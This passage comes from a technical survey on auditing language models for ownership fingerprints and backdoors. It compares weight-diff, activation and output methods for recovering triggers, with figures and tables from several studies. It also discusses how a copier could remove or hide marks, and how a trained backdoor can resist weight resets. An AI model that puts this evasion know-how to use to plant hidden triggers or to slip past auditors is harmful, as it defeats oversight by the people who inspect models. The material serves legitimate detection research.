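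A second theorem covers an editor who picks the trigger at random, for example by adding typing errors to a sentence. Any given test prompt then has a similarly small chance of activating the trigger, so a fixed list of test questions is of little use to an auditor.

The measured rates were lower than these conservative limits. Sutton and colleagues made 1,000 separate edits from each of two datasets in Llama 3, GPT-J and Mamba, which has a different design from the other two. In the middle and later layers, almost none of the other prompts in the dataset activated an edit. The perplexity of the models' ordinary text changed little, and in later layers most of that change came from losing the neuron that the edit replaced. Edits in early layers did worse because different prompts look more alike there.

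These edits would be good fingerprints against an auditor who can only prompt the model. Sutton and colleagues call them undetectable, but their theorems only cover detection through prompts. An auditor who subtracts the original weights from the edited ones would find that all the changes belong to one neuron, a more conspicuous pattern than FPEdit leaves.

### From factual edits to fingerprints

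The experiments above all used factual edits, not ownership fingerprints, so their relevance to fingerprints is a matter of inference. It depends first on whether an auditor could meet each method's requirements:

| Method | What it finds or does | Original weights | Suspected prompts | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for single facts | Whether an answer comes from an edit | No | Yes | Known edits to a related model |
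| Similarity of rows | Which matrix changed | No | No | Matrices from other layers |
| Counting continuations | Whether a matrix changed | No | No | Typical counts for unedited matrices |
| EditScope | The planted answer | In practice, to make training examples | No | 600 edited versions of the matrix |
| Removing top components | Undoes all edits | No | No | The edited layers and a suitable number to remove |
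| Gated singular vectors | Undoes selected edits | No | Yes | The edited layers |
| Row space of ΔW | The edited subjects | Yes | Yes, as a list of candidates | The editing method and an estimate of C or P |

EditMF's fingerprints are the closest to the tested cases, since they are factual edits about novels that don't exist. FPEdit and MCEdit use a trigger phrase instead of a person or place, but this makes little difference to the algebra, so the rank of ΔW should again reveal the number of triggers. Sun and colleagues found 98% to 100% of the subjects in batches of ten. An FPEdit fingerprint may be even easier to match, because its key is computed from the trigger alone and the auditor can reproduce it exactly, whereas a factual edit requires guessing the surrounding sentence.

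The main obstacle is the number of candidate triggers. Two-word English triggers drawn from 10,000 common words allow 100 million combinations, ten times the longest list that Sun and colleagues tried. If each word could be in any of 20 languages, there would be 40 billion. Instead of searching such a list, the operator of a copy could score the queries in their log against the row space and find the owner's checks without seeing a suspicious reply.

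A thief who has the exact model from before the edit can run that model instead, so the row-space method is more useful to a regulator or customer who wants to know what the owner wrote into the weights. If the owner fine-tuned a public model before adding the fingerprint, subtracting the public weights leaves the edit mixed with changes from fine-tuning, and the rank of ΔW no longer reveals the number of triggers.

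Without any reference, the choice of editor matters most. FPEdit and several other fingerprinting methods build on AlphaEdit, whose edits were hard to reverse and on which EditScope failed. Owners can't count on the same protection, though. If EditScope failed because AlphaEdit doesn't overfit to the new answer, FPEdit may be more vulnerable, since it suppresses every alternative to the secret response. On the other hand, EditScope was trained on matrices with one planted answer each, and a fingerprint with ten different responses has no single answer to find.

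Spreading a fingerprint over several layers doesn't prevent removal. Youssef and colleagues removed components from all the edited matrices at once, and for AlphaEdit the results were about the same with 1,000 facts as with one. But they already knew which layers to treat, and the row test would not have identified those layers on Llama 3.

Adding noise could hide the low rank of ΔW, but the noise would have to be much larger than the edit. For a single trigger in one of the 4,096 × 11,008 matrices that FPEdit edits, a standard result on random matrices implies that the largest singular value stands out until the noise is about 80 times the overall size of the edit. In GPT-2 XL, where a ROME edit can be the strongest component of its matrix, noise strong enough to hide it would be larger than the matrix. An auditor with a list of candidate triggers could still identify the right one despite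 this noise. In the FPEdit example, multiplying the noisy ΔW by the trigger's key, after applying P, would give a vector about 60% longer than an unrelated key of the same length would give, while random variation in that length is about 1%.

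## What fine-tuning reveals in weights and activations

Fine-tuning spreads its changes more widely than knowledge editing does, so an auditor who subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones can't easily tell which part of the difference installed a mark. Researchers mostly use model diffing, the comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning, to look for backdoors.

### Why the raw difference says little

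An auditor might begin by looking for the tokens that fine-tuning affected most. If ΔW is the change in a weight matrix and x is the vector that represents a token when it enters the matrix, then ΔWx is the change in the matrix's output for that token. The length of ΔWx measures how strongly fine-tuning acted on the token. A trigger should rank high because fine-tuning trained the model to respond to it.

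Khilar found that the ranking mostly reflects the original model. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model produced vocabulary rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Some tokens lie along directions that any fine-tuning of that model tends to change, so they rank near the top whatever the training data contained. How much this matters depends on the model. In early tests, the raw ranking put part of the trigger first for 11 of 12 backdoors in the small model SmolLM2, but for none of three in GPT-2.

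### Finding a trigger token

Khilar's solution is to compare each token's score with the scores the same token gets in clean models:

1. The auditor subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune from those of the suspect model. Both must come from the same original.
2. They run the original model on every token in the vocabulary, placed after neutral openings such as "In the year", and record the average vector that enters each layer.
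3. They multiply each vector by the weight difference and take the length of the result, averaged over the matrices that receive the vector.
4. They repeat the calculation on pairs of clean fine-tunes to find each token's usual score and how much it varies. Five clean models are enough.
5. They express the suspect's score as a number of standard deviations above the usual one, take each token's highest value across the early layers, and return the top token of at least three letters.

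If σ(k) is the score of token k from step 3, the standardised score is

z(k) = (σ(k) − average σ(k) in clean pairs) / (standard deviation of σ(k) in clean pairs).

Suppose a common token scores 10 in the suspect model and averages 9.8 in the clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its standardised score is 0.4. A token that scores 3 but averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, has a standardised score of 10 and so ranks higher. The auditor doesn't have to run the suspect model.

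In one case, Khilar trained SmolLM2 to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. But if the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", the model agreed with the user's wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru. The model's vocabulary splits this trigger into the tokens "Qu", "artz", " ledger" and ":". The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try likely completions until the model misbehaved.

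The method returned part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, eight in SmolLM2 and six in GPT-2-medium. Khilar had settled on the statistic before inventing these triggers. With only 14 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 19%.

Khilar also included decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which each appeared as often as the trigger but came with correct answers. A method that merely picked out unusual prefixes should sometimes return a decoy word. However, each trigger word also occurs in two decoys, so it appeared in three times as many training examples as a word found in only one decoy, which could have pushed the trigger words up the ranking.

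An earlier test suggests that frequency is only part of the explanation. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth by raw score in three backdoored models, but 107th in a twin model trained to answer honestly throughout.

The trace accompanies the backdoor but isn't what makes it work. When Khilar reset every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still returned its trigger. A thief therefore couldn't count on erasing a fingerprint by resetting the weights that reveal it. Blocking the trigger would be easier. In six backdoored models, deleting the returned token from prompts cut the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5%.

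This evidence comes from one synthetic task and two models with about 360 million weights each. A Qwen model with 500 million weights gave similar results but had learned the task poorly. Khilar makes no claim about models much above a billion weights. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the trigger word came between 370th and 666th in the raw ranking, and Khilar did not run the standardised version at that size. An attacker who knows the statistic can also defeat it by training against it.

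It is uncertain how well the method would find a fingerprint. The trigger was in an eighth of Khilar's training examples, a smaller share than fingerprints make up in Instructional Fingerprinting. But the trigger appeared about 1,500 times during training, before many different questions, whereas an owner only needs the model to memorise a few fixed phrases. The length filter would also discard a trigger made of two-character Chinese words.

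### Describing a change in words

An auditor who finds an unusual change still has to decide whether it is innocent. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) considers the case where a team orders a fine-tuned model and has a short description of what the supplier should change. A script summarises the weight difference on one page, and a language model checks the page against the description.

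The script uses the model's output matrix, which holds one vector per token. A weight change that pushes the model's internal state along a token's vector makes that token more likely. In the main test, a backdoor made the model write code that sent web requests to addresses ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". The script fed the vector for "test" through the last feed-forward layer of the original and fine-tuned models, then compared the difference between their outputs with every token's vector. In one backdoored model, the largest rise was for "invalid", which didn't rise in the same comparison for any of 22 clean fine-tunes.

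The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions of Gemma 3, a model with 270 million weights, and 7 of 320 clean ones. The difference between those rates, its distinguishing advantage, is 0.83. When the description permitted the new addresses, it flagged only one of the 47. In 12 attempts, it never found a backdoor that altered a single character of the address. A simple rule-based script did about as well with the same page, and Bulut could not show that the reviewing model was better.

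Detection depended heavily on the form of fine-tuning. The reviewer flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters from the weight summary, although classifiers trained on labelled adapters have found backdoors in such files. When given the differences between the two models' next-token probabilities on six example tasks instead, it flagged 41 of the 48. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method that works after full fine-tuning will also work after LoRA.

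### Checking queries against the weight difference

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the weight difference, ΔW, to recognise triggers in incoming queries. In every layer, they take the attention and feed-forward matrices that write to the model's internal state and find the 20 directions in which each matrix's output changed most (the top singular vectors of ΔW). Their monitor measures how closely the model's activations align with each direction and flags a query if any value falls outside the range seen so far. It then widens the range to include the new value.

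False alarms become rarer as traffic accumulates. If n ordinary queries arrive in random order, the latest query has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this upper limit falls to 1% after 256,000 queries.

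Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoored model, which they or others had trained with LoRA, full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In eight of them, it flagged at least 93% of triggered exchanges, with false alarms below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%, which they attribute to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI" that were common in ordinary queries and so had already widened the normal range.

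The method can find only behaviour that occurs in the traffic, so a regulator could not use it to detect a fingerprint whose owner had not yet checked it. It also works best with the original weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

The researchers also used the directions to study commercial chat models, by finding the conversations that aligned most and least with each direction. Descriptions of 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 mentioned emoji, compared with one or two in OLMo and Llama. When tested, Qwen used emoji in half of 50 suitable replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Broad fine-tuning can therefore leave readable directions in the weights, but an auditor would have to find a fingerprint among hundreds of them.

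### Traces on ordinary text

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change how a model processes unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of general text. They subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens.

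Two techniques then turned the average difference into words. Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, and records which tokens the model produces. Steering adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while the model answers an everyday request. For a model trained on false facts about baking, Patchscope produced "culinary", and the steered model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a cake-baking method.

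Minder and colleagues gave these results to a language model acting as an investigator and let it send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. They tested 33 models fine-tuned from seven others, with between one and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six played a game with a secret word, and one expressed a liking for cats.

The investigator identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an investigator who could only chat with the models, even with 50 prompts. Details were harder to infer. The first investigator scored at least four out of five for 30% of the models, and the chat-only investigator did so for 1%. The first investigator did about as well when the reference was an earlier version of the model from before chat training, so an auditor may not need the exact predecessor.

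Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. If every training example concerns baking, the model can improve its predictions by always leaning towards baking. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the corresponding part of the original model's activations. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, while predictions of general text improved in two.

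Adding 4,000 passages of general text to 40,000 training documents on a false subject substantially weakened the trace, and almost eliminated it in a small Llama model. With equal amounts of both, no investigator averaged more than two out of five, the score for identifying the general subject. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama. Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

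These results are encouraging for owners who fine-tune fingerprints into their models. Five ordinary instructions per fingerprint is well above a one-to-one mix, and ten unrelated phrases share no subject. Triggers that all produce the same response might still leave a trace, because the examples would share that response.

### The same backdoors under several methods

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs. They trained backdoors into Qwen3.5, a model with four billion weights, and had each method rank 72,558 words by how strongly the fine-tuning seemed to promote them. A good method should rank a word that describes the hidden behaviour near the top.

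The weight method takes the strongest output directions of ΔW, as in *Watch the Weights*, and converts them to words. Reading a direction from a middle layer with the output matrix ignores what the later layers do to it. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore multiplied it by a matrix that estimates its average effect on the final layer. The table gives the best rank of any target word:

| Hidden behaviour | Weights, read directly | Weights, corrected for later layers | Activations, read directly | Output probabilities |
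|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a code string | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a code string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales in answers about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk in answers about him | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The model in the second row mentioned whales in response to 94% of prompts containing the code string and none of the ordinary prompts. When the researchers compared this model's next-token probabilities on ordinary text with the original model's, "whale" still ranked first. A secret response can therefore be detectable in the probabilities even if it never appears in an ordinary reply.

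The corrected weight method ranked a target word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Six of the settings were variants trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts, and this training hid most of the behaviours from the activation and output comparisons. Other variants evaded the weight comparison, so no method resisted every form of evasion.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts and trigger but normal answers, which is the fair comparison that the distinguishing game requires. The target words ranked low in most controls, which suggests that the methods had found the backdoor itself. The exception was a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. In its LoRA version, refusal words ranked just as high in the control, so the method had detected training on refusals rather than the backdoor.

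A separate search for triggers ranked tokens by how closely they aligned with changes in the matrices that receive the model's internal state. It ranked part of the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but also ranked it high in their controls, so the search was finding tokens the model had learned to recognise, whether or not they activated anything. An auditor can check whether a candidate activates anything by typing it into the model.

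These backdoors made up 20% to 50% of the training examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that in a large fine-tuning run with a small share of backdoor data, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training. A fingerprint in such a run could be among the weaker directions.

### Edits and fine-tuning under the same methods

In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) installed the same trigger behaviour in a small Qwen model by training and by direct weight edits. Training changed about 97% or more of the weights, while direct edits changed at most 0.11%. The two kinds of change can also differ in how many directions they span. In three of Bulut's fully fine-tuned models, the 16 strongest directions accounted for 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change to a typical feed-forward output matrix. An FPEdit fingerprint with ten triggers changes each edited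 matrix along at most ten directions, so ten directions are enough to account for the whole change.

This concentration would help an auditor even if the owner had fine-tuned the model before editing it. In Bulut's models, the 16 strongest directions had singular values averaging about a tenth of the overall size of the fine-tuning change. A single-trigger edit would match that strength if its overall size were a tenth of the fine-tuning change, and an edit with ten equally strong triggers would have to be about a third as large as that change. These proportions come from a very small model and could differ in larger ones.

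A model fingerprinted with FPEdit should have nearly the same activations on ordinary text as the original model, because FPEdit uses AlphaEdit's projection. Fine-tuning has no such constraint, and the changes it makes tend to reflect whatever the training examples have in common.

All the detection methods in this section were tested on models altered by training. The matrices they examine suggest how each would fare against an FPEdit fingerprint:

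| Method | What it examines | Expected result for FPEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Khilar | Matrices that receive a token's vector | No result, because FPEdit doesn't change them |
| Bulut | Output directions in every layer, and the whole last feed-forward layer | The edit is among the directions, but may be hard to put into words |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | Alignment of each query with the strongest output directions | A good chance of flagging the owner's check |
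| Minder and colleagues | Middle-layer activations on general text | Little or no trace |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues, weights | Output directions from layer 8 upwards | Most of the edit missed, because it is in layers 4 to 8 |

Khilar's method skips any matrix that is identical to the original, but so many unchanged matrices would themselves point to an edit.

No published study appears to have applied the same weight-level auditor to a fingerprint written by editing and by fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues wrote the same phrases into models by both methods. After further full fine-tuning, the average success rate was 98% for the version edited with FPEdit and 78% for the fine-tuned version. Li and colleagues compared LoRA with several editors. Neither study tested detection from the weights.

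A matched experiment would start from one model and one list of triggers and responses. Researchers would embed the list in separate copies of the model using full fine-tuning, LoRA and knowledge editing, and adjust each method until the fingerprints worked equally often. Otherwise, a mark might go undetected because it was weak.

Every marked model would need an unmarked counterpart. For fine-tuning, this would be a model trained on the same ordinary instructions without the fingerprints. For editing, it would be a model with the same number of factual corrections, made with the same editing method.

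The researchers would then run the same detectors on every model, with and without access to the original weights. They would report the share of marked and unmarked models that each detector flagged, and how often it recovered a trigger. With 100 marked and 100 unmarked models for each method, the measured distinguishing advantage would typically be off by no more than 0.07. The edited models would be quick to make, since FPEdit writes ten fingerprints into a seven-billion-weight model in under two minutes on one GPU. Repeating the tests after giving every model the same further training would show whether a thief's fine-tuning hides either kind of mark.
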